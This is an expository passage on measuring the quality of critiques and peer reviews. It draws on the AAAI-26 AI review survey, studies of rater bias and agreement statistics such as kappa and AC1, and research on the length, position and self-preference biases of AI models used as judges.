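The largest source of opinions about AI critiques is AAAI-26, a major AI conference that added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the AI review system on OpenAI's GPT-5. Their paper, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describes the system and a voluntary survey that drew 5,834 responses from programme committee members and authors. Each response concerned one review, human or AI. People rated their agreement with a series of statements from −2 to 2. The table gives the mean for AI reviews minus the mean for human reviews.

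| Statement | AI minus human |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | +0.61 |
| It made useful suggestions about presentation | +0.54 |
| It made useful suggestions about research design | +0.49 |
| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |
| It made technical errors of its own | +0.22 |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

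The first figure is easy to mistake for a measurement of accuracy. It records what people thought, and nobody in the survey checked the errors. Authors know their own papers well, so their opinion is worth something, but they and the committee also thought that the AI reviews made more technical errors. Both results would make sense if the AI reviews simply contained more technical claims, true and false. (Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers with planted errors, which is better evidence that it can find real ones.)

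About 320 respondents wrote comments, and their most common complaints included nitpicking, excessive length, and poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. Yet 53.9% of respondents considered the AI reviews useful, while 20.2% did not. The simplest explanation is that people valued the reviews' thoroughness and tolerated the nitpicks.

The averages can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the AI reviews with the most nitpicks got better or worse ratings than the others. Someone with the individual responses could check whether, among equally thorough AI reviews, the ones with more nitpicks seemed less useful. But a rater may say that a review dwells on minor issues and still credit it for them when asked about thoroughness. In the padding trial, text with no content raised the coverage score, so a true but trivial objection presumably would too.

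CriticGPT's results are consistent with this, since raters showed no sign of rewarding the human revisions that removed some of its nitpicks. Raters may forgive nitpicks fairly easily when they don't have to deal with them, but an author who has to answer twenty objections before a deadline may not.

Two features of the survey complicate the comparison with human reviews. The AI reviews were labeled as AI, and people may hold a machine to a different standard. In the survey, 55.6% of respondents said the review showed abilities beyond what they had expected from AI. The AI reviews also gave no score or recommendation, so authors couldn't mark them down for recommending rejection, as they tend to do with human reviews. This may partly explain why the differences were larger among authors than among committee members.

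The overall figures also mix different groups of raters. Committee members supplied about 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors supplied about 65% of the responses about human reviews. If one group is generally more generous than the other, the overall figures for AI and human reviews would differ even if the reviews were equally good.

People seem to have liked the AI reviews more than they relied on them. Among respondents on the committee side, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. But an accurate review can leave a reader's evaluation unchanged by confirming what they already think.

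### Testing for a bias by editing one feature

Anyone who collects preferences can run a small version of the padding trial on their own raters. They start with a set of critiques and a list of the claims in each. An editor writes a second version of each critique, changing only one feature, and another person, who doesn't know the purpose, lists the claims in the new version. If the two lists don't match, the edit has changed the content and the editor has to redo it.

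The editor can lengthen a critique by restating points it already makes, and can vary its harshness by changing the balance of praise and blame, as Amabile did. Replacing "may" with "will" may be enough to make it sound more confident.

If a language model does the rewriting, an instruction about tone can change much more than tone. When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer facts that could be wrong. The researchers therefore left out the refusals and counted the real errors themselves. Without that count, they couldn't have told whether the workers were responding to the tone or to the content.

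If raters normally choose between two critiques, they should do so in the test as well. But a rater who sees both versions of the same critique will probably spot the edit, so each version should instead be compared with the same set of other critiques. Suppose the originals win 50% of these comparisons and the padded versions win 60%. Padding then raises a critique's win rate with these raters by ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a test needs nearly 400 comparisons for each version, and more if each rater supplies many of them.

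A test of how confidence affects ratings should include false claims, because a confident tone does the most harm when the claim is false. The editor writes a firm and a hedged version of a true claim and of a false one. Attentive raters should mark down the false claim more when it is firm, because confidence makes the critic's error worse. If they mark it down less, the firm tone is keeping them from noticing the error.

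Answering the question AAAI-26 left open about nitpicks also requires editing a critique, this time to change its content. The editor adds five true but trivial claims to a critique that makes two serious ones. If raters prefer the longer version, they are rewarding nitpicks. If they call it more thorough but like it less overall, they value thoroughness but can tell when the extra points aren't useful.

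### Adjusting preferences for length

An editing test reveals a bias but doesn't correct the preferences somebody has already collected. For length, one possible correction is a regression, which estimates how much of a critic's success goes with the length of its critiques. One version uses this formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + β × ln(L_A / L_B)))

Here L_A and L_B are the lengths of the two critiques, β is the weight that raters appear to give to length, and q is critic A's lead over critic B when their critiques are equally long. Without the length term, the model is the Elo formula on a different scale. Fitting q and β to the raters' preferences gives critic A's adjusted win rate, 1 / (1 + e^−q).

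Suppose critic A's critiques are typically 2.5 times as long as critic B's, and raters prefer A's 64% of the time. A 64% win rate means that the exponent, q + β × ln(2.5), is about 0.58. If the program estimates β at 0.5, length accounts for 0.5 × ln(2.5), or 0.46, which leaves 0.12 for q. Adjusting for length therefore lowers A's win rate from 64% to 53%.

The program can estimate β only because the critiques' relative lengths vary from one comparison to the next. If A's critiques were always 2.5 times as long as B's, the preferences would look the same whether raters preferred A's critiques for their length or their content.

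The padding trial gives a rough idea of how large β can be. Padding multiplied the average length by 2.8 and gave a 64% chance of a higher score, which corresponds to a β of about 0.56. Where CriticGPT's training data included human critiques, the models' critiques were about 2.5 times as long as the human ones. At that β, length alone would produce a win rate of about 62%, almost the same as CriticGPT's 62.8% against people on natural bugs.

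The close match is partly luck. The raters were different people with different instructions, which included favouring concise critiques, and the critiques in the final comparison may have had other lengths. The calculation shows that a bias of the size Goldberg and colleagues measured would be large enough to matter, but not that CriticGPT won because of length. A preference rate in the low sixties is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the critiques' lengths.

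The regression can also remove credit that a critic has earned. Suppose raters care about real faults, not length, and describing a fault takes about 60 words. On one program, critic A reports four faults in 240 words and critic B reports two in 120. On other programs the numbers vary, but the longer critique always has more faults, so raters rightly prefer it every time. The regression uses only the preferences and word counts, so it attributes A's success to length and adjusts A's win rate towards 50%.

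Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. As an approximation:

estimated β ≈ true β + γ × δ

The true β is how much raters like length for its own sake, γ is how much they value an additional real fault, and δ is how many additional real faults come with extra length. The adjustment is fair only if γ × δ is close to zero. Maddi and Miotti's result suggests that δ may be above zero for long referee reports, and the results for CriticGPT show the same for critiques of code.

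If somebody has checked which faults are real, one way to reduce this problem is to include the number of confirmed faults in the regression alongside length. β then mainly reflects the effect of length that those faults don't explain. Another way is to estimate β from a padding test on the same raters. Padding adds no real faults, so δ is zero by design and the estimate can go straight into the formula. However, raters may respond differently to repetition than to the ordinary wordiness of a long critique.

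A simpler method is to compare only critiques of similar length. In their analysis of authors' ratings, Goldberg and colleagues paired two reviews only if the longer was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter. But when one critic nearly always writes more than the other, few pairs remain, and those may come from unusual works.

If none of this is possible, it helps to publish both the raw and the adjusted win rates. As long as raters like length and longer critiques find more real faults, the raw rate is too high for the longer critic and the adjusted rate is too low. In the example above, a fair rate would lie between 53% and 64%.

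A developer can also avoid much of the problem by giving every critic the same word limit before collecting preferences. Biswas and colleagues expect that tighter limits would easily fix the excessive length of the AAAI-26 reviews. But a limit changes what raters are grading, because a critic that finds ten faults may have room for only four. For many readers that is a fair test, since the critic must choose which faults matter most, and respondents at AAAI-26 thought the AI reviews did this badly.

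## Choosing the raters and measuring their agreement

An editing test measures the biases of its own raters, which other raters may not share. Raters of critiques are usually the criticised work's authors, its other reviewers, editors, outside experts or paid contractors. These groups differ in how well they know the work and what they stand to gain from the grade.

### Authors

Authors know their own work best, so they can often tell at once that a critic has misread a table or overlooked an appendix. But they also want the work to succeed. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* reports that on SciRev, a website where researchers rate their experiences with journals, authors whose papers were accepted gave the review process an average of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.2 from those whose papers were rejected. That gap doesn't prove bias, because weak papers may also attract hasty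 reviews.

Goldberg and colleagues ran a better test on the NeurIPS 2022 reviews. They looked for pairs of similar-length reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection, that the same author had rated. At least two non-authors also had to have rated each review, with average scores for the two reviews within one point of each other. This left 418 pairs. Authors scored the accepting review 1.41 points higher on the seven-point scale, and it had an 82% chance of getting the higher score, with ties counted as half.

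Narrower questions didn't remove the bias. On five-point scales, authors rated the accepting review about one point higher for coverage, understanding and constructive feedback, and 1.28 points higher for how well it supported its evaluations.

Some of the difference may come from authors' knowledge rather than bias. A review that recommends rejection probably makes more objections, and the author may be the only rater who can tell that one of them is false. Matching the reviews on other people's scores can't rule this out. But authors also tend to overrate their papers. At NeurIPS 2021, their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, while the real rate was about 26% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Someone that confident will probably consider most rejections mistaken. The authors in the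 matched analysis also had nothing to gain, since their ratings affected neither the reviewers nor the papers. They might be less fair if a low rating could discredit a hostile review.

Authors don't consistently favour AI critics or human ones. In the AAAI-26 survey of authors and committee members, respondents rated AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria. *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from 109 life-science authors. They already had human reviews from Review Commons, a preprint review service, and then received an AI review of the same paper from a tool called qed. They rated the human reviews higher for scientific understanding and insight, and the two kinds about equal for clarity and politeness.

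The comparison favoured the human reviews because authors compared one AI review with all the human reviews of their paper, usually three. They also knew which review was the AI's. Lemberger runs Review Commons and the other two researchers founded qed, so the team had an interest in both kinds of review. Lemberger and colleagues interpret the ratings only qualitatively, and they used an early version of the tool.

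Review Commons doesn't accept or reject papers, so authors there had less reason to resent the human reviewers than authors at AAAI-26 did. That may partly explain why human reviews did worse at AAAI-26, though the fields and the AI tools also differed. Resentment can't be the whole explanation, since Biswas and colleagues found that authors considered the AI reviews more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

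Asking authors for evidence instead of a score uses their knowledge without relying on their fairness. An author who thinks a claim is false can point to the passage that refutes it, and someone with no stake in the paper can decide whether the author is right.

### Reviewers, editors, experts and contractors

Another reviewer of the same paper has also read it closely, and usually has less reason than its authors to want it accepted. But such a reviewer has already taken a position on the paper, and may prefer critiques that repeat it to critiques that find a fault they missed. Goldberg and colleagues recruited 2,395 such reviewers but didn't test for this bias. Someone with their data could check whether raters give higher scores to reviews whose recommendation is close to their own.

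Editors read many critiques, so they know the range, and they want critiques that help them decide. They seldom know the paper as well as its reviewers do. Still, Goldberg and colleagues describe an older study in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. The editors' ratings correlated somewhat with the number of flaws each review reported.

Editors may also favour reviewers they picked themselves. Neuroscience editors at the journal PLOS ONE rated reviews slightly lower when the manuscript's authors, rather than the editors, had suggested the reviewer. The editors knew who had suggested each reviewer, and *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* acknowledges that this probably affected their ratings. Hiding the source of each critique from raters can prevent this.

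Some studies use only one editor. In a study at the medical publisher BMJ Group, described on the Peer Review Congress website, one experienced editor rated all the AI and human reviews. The editor's strictness applies equally to every critic, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But if the editor likes or dislikes the way AI models write, there is no second rater whose ratings could reveal that bias.

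Outside experts have little stake in a paper, but they have to learn it first. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists check individual claims in reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists chose papers they felt qualified to judge, and still needed about three hours for each. Outside experts can also be biased in other ways, since the evaluators who preferred padded reviews were all outsiders.

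Paid contractors have no stake in the work, and a developer can hire many of them, give them detailed instructions and check samples of their judgments. But if they are paid a fixed amount per critique, they earn less per hour by checking every claim, and if a supervisor checks their scores, they may give the score they think the supervisor expects. They are also the raters most likely to lack the necessary knowledge, which matters less for code they can run than for a claim about immunology.

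### How often raters agree

Nobody can look up the true quality of an ordinary critique, so researchers often start by checking whether independent raters agree. Goldberg and colleagues looked at cases where two people had rated the same two reviews, and counted how often they disagreed about which review deserved the higher score. They disagreed in 28% to 32% of cases, depending on the question, compared with the 50% expected if people scored at random.

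These figures leave out ties, which made up 29% of the comparisons of overall quality. If raters had to choose and settled every tie with a coin toss, they would disagree roughly 35% of the time or more. A developer who makes raters pick a winner should expect a disagreement rate closer to that.

Raters of papers don't agree much more often. By the same measure, reviewers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed in 25% to 30% of cases. Even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues.

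The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much this affects decisions by sending a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the larger 2021 experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed by both committees | 166 | 882 |
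| Papers only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers but only about half of the acceptances. The first figure is higher because the committees rejected most papers and so agreed on many rejections. The 2021 experiment also counted 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

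The committees disagreed most about which papers were best. In 2021 they picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three were on both lists. These choices also depended on how broadly a paper would appeal, but raters asked to pick the best of several good critiques may disagree similarly.

In 24 other cases, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Committee members discuss papers before deciding, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people judging independently. The same applies to raters who discuss critiques before scoring them.

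Journal referees also show low agreement. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. On average, referees' agreement about which manuscripts were better accounted for about 34% of the variation in their ratings. Larger studies found less agreement, probably because small studies are easier to publish when they report high agreement. The true average may therefore be lower, and an analysis that gave more weight to large studies put it at 23%.

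Recruiting specialists doesn't necessarily improve agreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of Norwegian grant applications. Hand-picked experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more.

Raters sometimes have good reasons to disagree. A statistician and a biologist may disagree about a paper because they notice different things, and Bornmann and colleagues quote researchers who consider too much agreement a sign that the referees are too alike. Raters may also agree on a critique's strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. To measure this, Goldberg and colleagues looked for the rule that best converted a rater's four narrower scores into an overall score. Raters' overall scores differed from the rule's by about 0.45 of a point on average. Separate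 rules for authors, reviewers and the other groups fit no better, so the groups seem to weigh the criteria in similar ways. Telling raters what the critique is for should reduce disagreement about how to weigh its strengths and weaknesses.

### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high simply because one answer is very common. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists independently judged 908 of the claims, and they agreed on whether a claim was correct 85.8% of the time. Two statistics that adjust for agreement by chance give very different impressions of the same judgments, with Cohen's kappa at 0.28 and Gwet's AC1 at 0.82. Both have the form:

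(p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The statistics differ in how they calculate p_e. If both raters mark a share p of the claims as correct, then:

- for kappa, p_e = p² + (1 − p)²
- for AC1, p_e = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose two raters judge 100 claims, with results close to those of the scientists:

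| | Second rater: correct | Second rater: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: correct | 82 | 7 |
| First rater: incorrect | 7 | 4 |

The two raters agree on 86 of the 100 claims, and each marks 89 as correct. Two people who each marked 89% of claims as correct at random would agree on about 80% of them. Kappa counts only the raters' small margin above that level, so it is 0.0558/0.1958, or 0.28. For AC1, chance agreement (p_e) is only 0.1958, so the result is 0.6642/0.8042, or 0.83.

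Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and some prefer AC1 because of it. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* gives examples from psychiatric diagnosis. For one disorder, pairs of raters agreed on at least 88% of patients, but kappa was as low as 0.57, while AC1 was never below 0.76. Supporters of AC1 argue that chance agreement should never exceed 50%, whereas kappa's p_e can approach 100%.

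For grading critics, though, AC1 can be badly misleading. Two raters who each mark 95% of claims as correct at random, without reading them, will agree on about 90.5% of claims. Their kappa is zero, as it should be, but their AC1 is about 0.90.

A grader most needs to know whether raters agree about which claims are false. Of the 11 claims that the first rater calls incorrect in the table above, the second rater calls only 4 incorrect. Kappa is low because of this disagreement, while percent agreement and AC1 mostly reflect the many claims that both raters accept. A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are careless, because a few mistakes are enough to lower it when false claims are rare.

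Verbal labels add to the confusion. Kim and colleagues call an AC1 of 0.82 "almost perfect", a label from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed for kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* mentions that Landis and Koch admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1.

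The choice of statistic also affects which judgments look difficult. The scientists judged whether each claim was correct, how significant it was (on a three-level scale), and whether it came with enough evidence.

| Judgment | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence or not | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

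Kim and colleagues conclude that significance was the most subjective of the three. Percent agreement and AC1 support this, but by kappa the raters agreed on significance slightly more than on the other two.

Kappa can also differ widely between two sets of claims with similar percent agreement. The scientists agreed on the correctness of 84.7% of human-written claims and 87.6% of AI-written ones, but kappa was 0.12 for the human claims and 0.47 for the AI claims. If both raters called equally many claims incorrect, these figures imply that when one rejected a human claim, the other did too only about a fifth of the time, compared with a little over half the time for AI claims. The AI critics had to state each claim in a fixed format with quotations as evidence, which may have made their mistakes easier to identify. Raters also had to reject unclear claims, so some of the disagreement about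 human claims may be about how clearly they were written.

Publishing the full two-by-two table avoids most of these problems, because readers can calculate all three statistics from it.

### How many raters to use

If one rater is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average several. How many are necessary depends on where their disagreements come from. Goldberg and colleagues used a simple model that Cortes and Lawrence had applied to scores for papers:

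score = quality of the critique + rater's offset + noise

The offset, also called miscalibration, is how generous or harsh a rater is in general. Noise is everything else particular to one rater's view of one critique, including both passing moods and lasting tastes, such as a dislike of critiques that focus on statistics. The model treats all three parts as random and independent, and estimates the variance of each.

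The variance of quality was 0.581, so critiques typically differed from the average by about three-quarters of a point on the seven-point scale. For reviewers, meta-reviewers and outside experts, the variance of the offset was about 0.45 times the variance of quality. The variance of the noise was 1.47 times the variance of quality, so a single score contains more noise than information about the critique. Scores for papers at NeurIPS 2014 were somewhat better, with ratios of 0.19 for the offset and about 1.0 for the noise.

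The offset varied much more among authors, at 0.78. This is probably partly another effect of their bias, because an author who gets only rejections may mark down all the reviews, and the model will count that as general harshness.

Averaging the scores of k raters divides the variance of the offset and the noise by k. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from quality, is then:

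reliability = 1 / (1 + (0.45 + 1.47)/k) = 1 / (1 + 1.92/k)

This is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k raters. The formula applies when each critique has its own raters. If the same people rate every critique, their offsets shift all the scores equally and cancel out of any comparison, so the formula becomes 1 / (1 + 1.47/k).

| Raters per critique | Different raters for each critique | Same raters for every critique |
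|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Researchers often consider a reliability of 0.75 good. Reaching it takes six raters per critique if each critique has different raters, or five if the same raters grade every critique. By the same reasoning, according to Hesselberg and colleagues, grant applications need between 6 and 15 reviewers. The Norwegian applications in their data had about five on average.

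Bornmann and colleagues describe a grant-review trial that got better results by having a few experts read every proposal in their subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers, the reliability of their ratings of the researchers reached 0.88. These readers were also more expert than ordinary reviewers and received a small payment, so the improvement didn't come only from cancelling offsets between harsh and lenient reviewers.

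Adding raters probably helps more than removing unusual ones. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each score was from the average for its application, and only 3.1% of the variation in that distance came from stable differences between reviewers. Most of the variation came from the applications or was unexplained, so there was no small group of bad reviewers to exclude.

A developer who only wants to know which of two critics is better on average doesn't need a reliable grade for every critique, and will usually get a more precise comparison by spreading the ratings over more works. Suppose each critic gets 300 ratings, and each rater scores both critiques of a work. Under the model, if the two critiques of a work vary in quality independently, three raters on each of 100 works give a margin of error about a third wider than one rater on each of 300 works. Some works still need a second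 rater so that the developer can measure agreement. Kim and colleagues used a second rater for 27 of their 82 papers.

### Biases that raters share

In the model, "quality" means whatever raters agree on. If they all like long critiques, the model counts length as part of quality. A more complete version would separate the two:

score = true quality + shared bias + rater's offset + noise

Averaging over more raters shrinks the last two terms but doesn't change the shared bias. That bias is indistinguishable from true quality in ordinary ratings, because both make raters agree.

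If raters favor padding, using more of them makes a padded critique more likely to be wrongly judged better. Suppose two critiques are equally good, but one is padded, and the padding adds 0.56 of a point to its score, as it did in the length trial. The model then predicts that one rater's score for the padded critique will be higher than another rater's score for the original about 65% of the time, close to the 64% in the trial. With five raters for each critique, the padded one has the higher average about 80% of the time, and with twenty raters, about 95%.

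Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about committees. If two committees chose papers by counting references, they would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They add that when mistakes are unavoidable, some inconsistency may be preferable, because it keeps one kind of paper from always being rejected.

Choosing raters from several groups helps if the groups have different biases. For example, people who haven't written the paper don't share its author's dislike of rejection, so adding them reduces the effect of that bias. But a mixed panel of reviewers and more senior meta-reviewers would not have removed the preference for padding, because both groups had it.

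## Using an AI model as the rater

An AI judge can read a manuscript and two reviews in minutes, and it has no stake in the grade. One model can also grade every critique, so no critic gets a harsher rater than another. But thousands of grades from one model still come from a single rater, so if it rewards something besides accuracy, that bias affects every grade.

### Setting up the judge

The judge's prompt contains the critiques, instructions for grading them, and usually the work they criticise. The instructions often include a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what deserves a high or low score on each. The judge either scores each critique separately or picks the better of two.

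In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare human reviews of research manuscripts with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The judge first identified, from the manuscript alone, which of seven areas applied, such as methods, framing, or figures and tables. It then ranked the two reviews overall and within each area, and scored each from 0 to 10. Fixing the list of areas in advance keeps the judge from choosing criteria that favor one of the reviews.

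Language models often favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so a careful grader runs each comparison twice and swaps the order. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, a news report on the Harvard study, Dolan (2026) explains that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first text produces no wins. A judge that picks at random gives each review a win in a quarter of the pairs and contradicts itself in the remaining half. The rate of contradictions is worth publishing because it shows how often the verdict changed when the order was swapped. Swapping does not correct most other biases, such as a preference for longer reviews, because they don't depend on order.

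Models also tend to favour their own writing. For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT models rewrite scientific papers and AI reviewers score both versions. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for the rewrites more than a Claude reviewer did. King and Worthington therefore used a critic and a judge from different companies. This reduces the problem without removing it, because models may also favour AI-written text in general.

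### Giving the judge a reference critique

OpenAI's contractors agreed much more often about critiques of code when they had a description of the inserted bug. An AI judge gets similar help from a reference critique, which is a trusted critique of the same work that the judge uses as a standard. *CriticEval* (Lan and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for AI critics, gave GPT-4 annotated critiques to use in this way.

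In *MM-CRITIC*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to tasks that involve images. They collected 4,471 answers from AI models and had GPT-4o write a reference critique of each. GPT-4o was given the correct answer, or a reference answer if the question was open-ended, so it had information the critics lacked. GPT-4.1 then compared each critic's text with the reference critique and scored it from 0 to 10, with the reference critique fixed at 8. Without a fixed point like this, a judge's standard for an 8 may vary from one answer to the next.

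Longer critiques still scored higher, and every critic that averaged above 8 wrote long ones. The critics also had to label each answer correct or incorrect, which gives a rough check on the scores. The table shows six of the eighteen critics, all of them now old models.

| Critic | Correct verdicts on the answers | Average critique score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 7.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 8.51 |
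| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 83.4% | 6.91 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.1% | 8.10 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 7.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 82.9% | 8.22 |

The two Qwen models belong to the same series. The smaller one gave slightly fewer correct verdicts, but its critiques scored 1.3 points higher. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the critiques' length. o4-mini gave the most accurate verdicts, but three less accurate critics got higher critique scores.

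This doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 rewarded length itself. A critic can reach the right verdict but explain it badly, and a long critique may help the reader by working through the mistake step by step. An editing test like the padding trial would show whether GPT-4.1 was rewarding length or better explanations.

Zeng and colleagues also checked whether the choice of models had affected the ranking. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new references, and used both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges on five of the critics. The ranking stayed the same, except that the Claude judge swapped o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The swap put OpenAI's model ahead of Anthropic's, the opposite of what we would expect if the Claude judge favoured Anthropic's models. This is some evidence against favouritism, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards length, because judges that all give long critiques higher scores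 would also agree on the ranking.

References become less useful as critics improve. If a critic finds a real fault that the reference omits, the judge has nothing to compare it with and may treat the claim as a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 8.51 was already above the value assigned to the reference. A judge that scores a critique above the reference is relying on its own assessment of what the reference lacks.

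Another part of *MM-CRITIC* suggests that AI judges struggle when two answers are close in quality. Nine models picked the better of two answers. They were right 73% to 87% of the time when one answer was poor and the other mediocre, but only 48% to 72% of the time when one was mediocre and the other good. Guessing would have given 50%. GPT-4o had decided which answers were good, so some of the errors may have been GPT-4o's. Current models would surely do better on these questions, but two strong critics may also write critiques that are harder to tell apart.

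### Length, vagueness and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges and reward models more directly. The researchers edited answers to ordinary questions, exaggerating one feature at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in about 40% of cases. In existing preference data, these features went with slightly lower ratings from people (an average correlation of −0.12) but higher ratings from a strong reward model (+0.36).

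An AI judge can have biases that people don't share. Tolerance of vagueness is probably the most troublesome for grading critiques, because a vague objection is hard to prove false. "The evaluation could be more thorough," for example, applies to nearly every paper. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers rely heavily on similarly vague questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers in their sample, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. A judge that tolerates vagueness will give credit for such questions even though the critic could have written them without reading the paper.

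King and Worthington, citing a 2026 study by Fichtl and colleagues, describe a related problem: an AI review that reads well can get a higher overall score than it deserves, even if it makes only general points or points that the manuscript doesn't support. Asking for a quotation of the relevant passage with each claim should help, because a judge can at least check whether the quotation exists and supports the point.

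Using several AI judges is another common precaution, but it helps less than using several people. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data make similar ones. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then k judges are worth only as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.4. Ten judges are then worth about 2.2 independent judges, and even a thousand would be worth less than 2.5.

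Nobody knows the value of ρ for judges of critiques. Baumann and colleagues measured something similar, the correlation between reviewers' scores for papers, and found 0.49 between AI reviewers but only 0.15 between AI and human reviewers. Some of the agreement among AI reviewers may reflect the papers' quality. Human reviewers also agree poorly with each other, so no reviewer could match them closely. Still, the gap suggests that AI reviewers share tastes that people don't have.

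### The case for AI reviewers at Harvard

King and Worthington's study is the most ambitious use of an AI judge on critiques so far, and its design gave the human reviewers several advantages. The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review faculty members' drafts before journal submission. The experts read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half, and know that good work may bring another paid assignment. Of the 74 manuscript authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The researchers also informally consulted former journal editors, who called these reviews among the best they had seen.

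The study covered all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews. Claude reviewed each manuscript in two ways. In one, it had only the anonymised manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives people. In the other, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote the custom prompt before any judging, left the rubric out of it, and didn't adjust it to the judge's scores.

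King and Worthington report that the judges ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in every pair. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources.

King and Worthington had expected the AI to do better only in some areas. Other recent studies had given mixed results, and King and Worthington mention two from 2026. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. The editors, who did not know which reviews were by AI, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.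 These results may not conflict, because the first study compared the points reviewers raised and the second compared editors' ratings. Editors could give a fluent review a high rating even if it raised fewer points.

A near-perfect win rate from an AI judge invites suspicion, and King and Worthington tested several ways in which it could mislead:

- **Missing evidence.** GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the two reviews alone, so it couldn't look up what the manuscript said. In a later check it also had the manuscript, and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. It never preferred the human review in both orders.
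- **Style.** To see whether GPT-5.5 simply liked AI prose, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their lead.
- **Length.** The lead also held among reviews of similar length, as Turner reports.
- **Accuracy.** They checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, which produced the figure of about a third.
- **Human judgment.** Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that AI had written any of the reviews. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

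The editors' 26 out of 30 is 87%, the same as the bottom of the published range, so that figure may be theirs. If the 30 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is larger, because Dolan's account suggests that all three editors saw the same ten pairs. Even so, this result would be very unlikely if editors had no preference.

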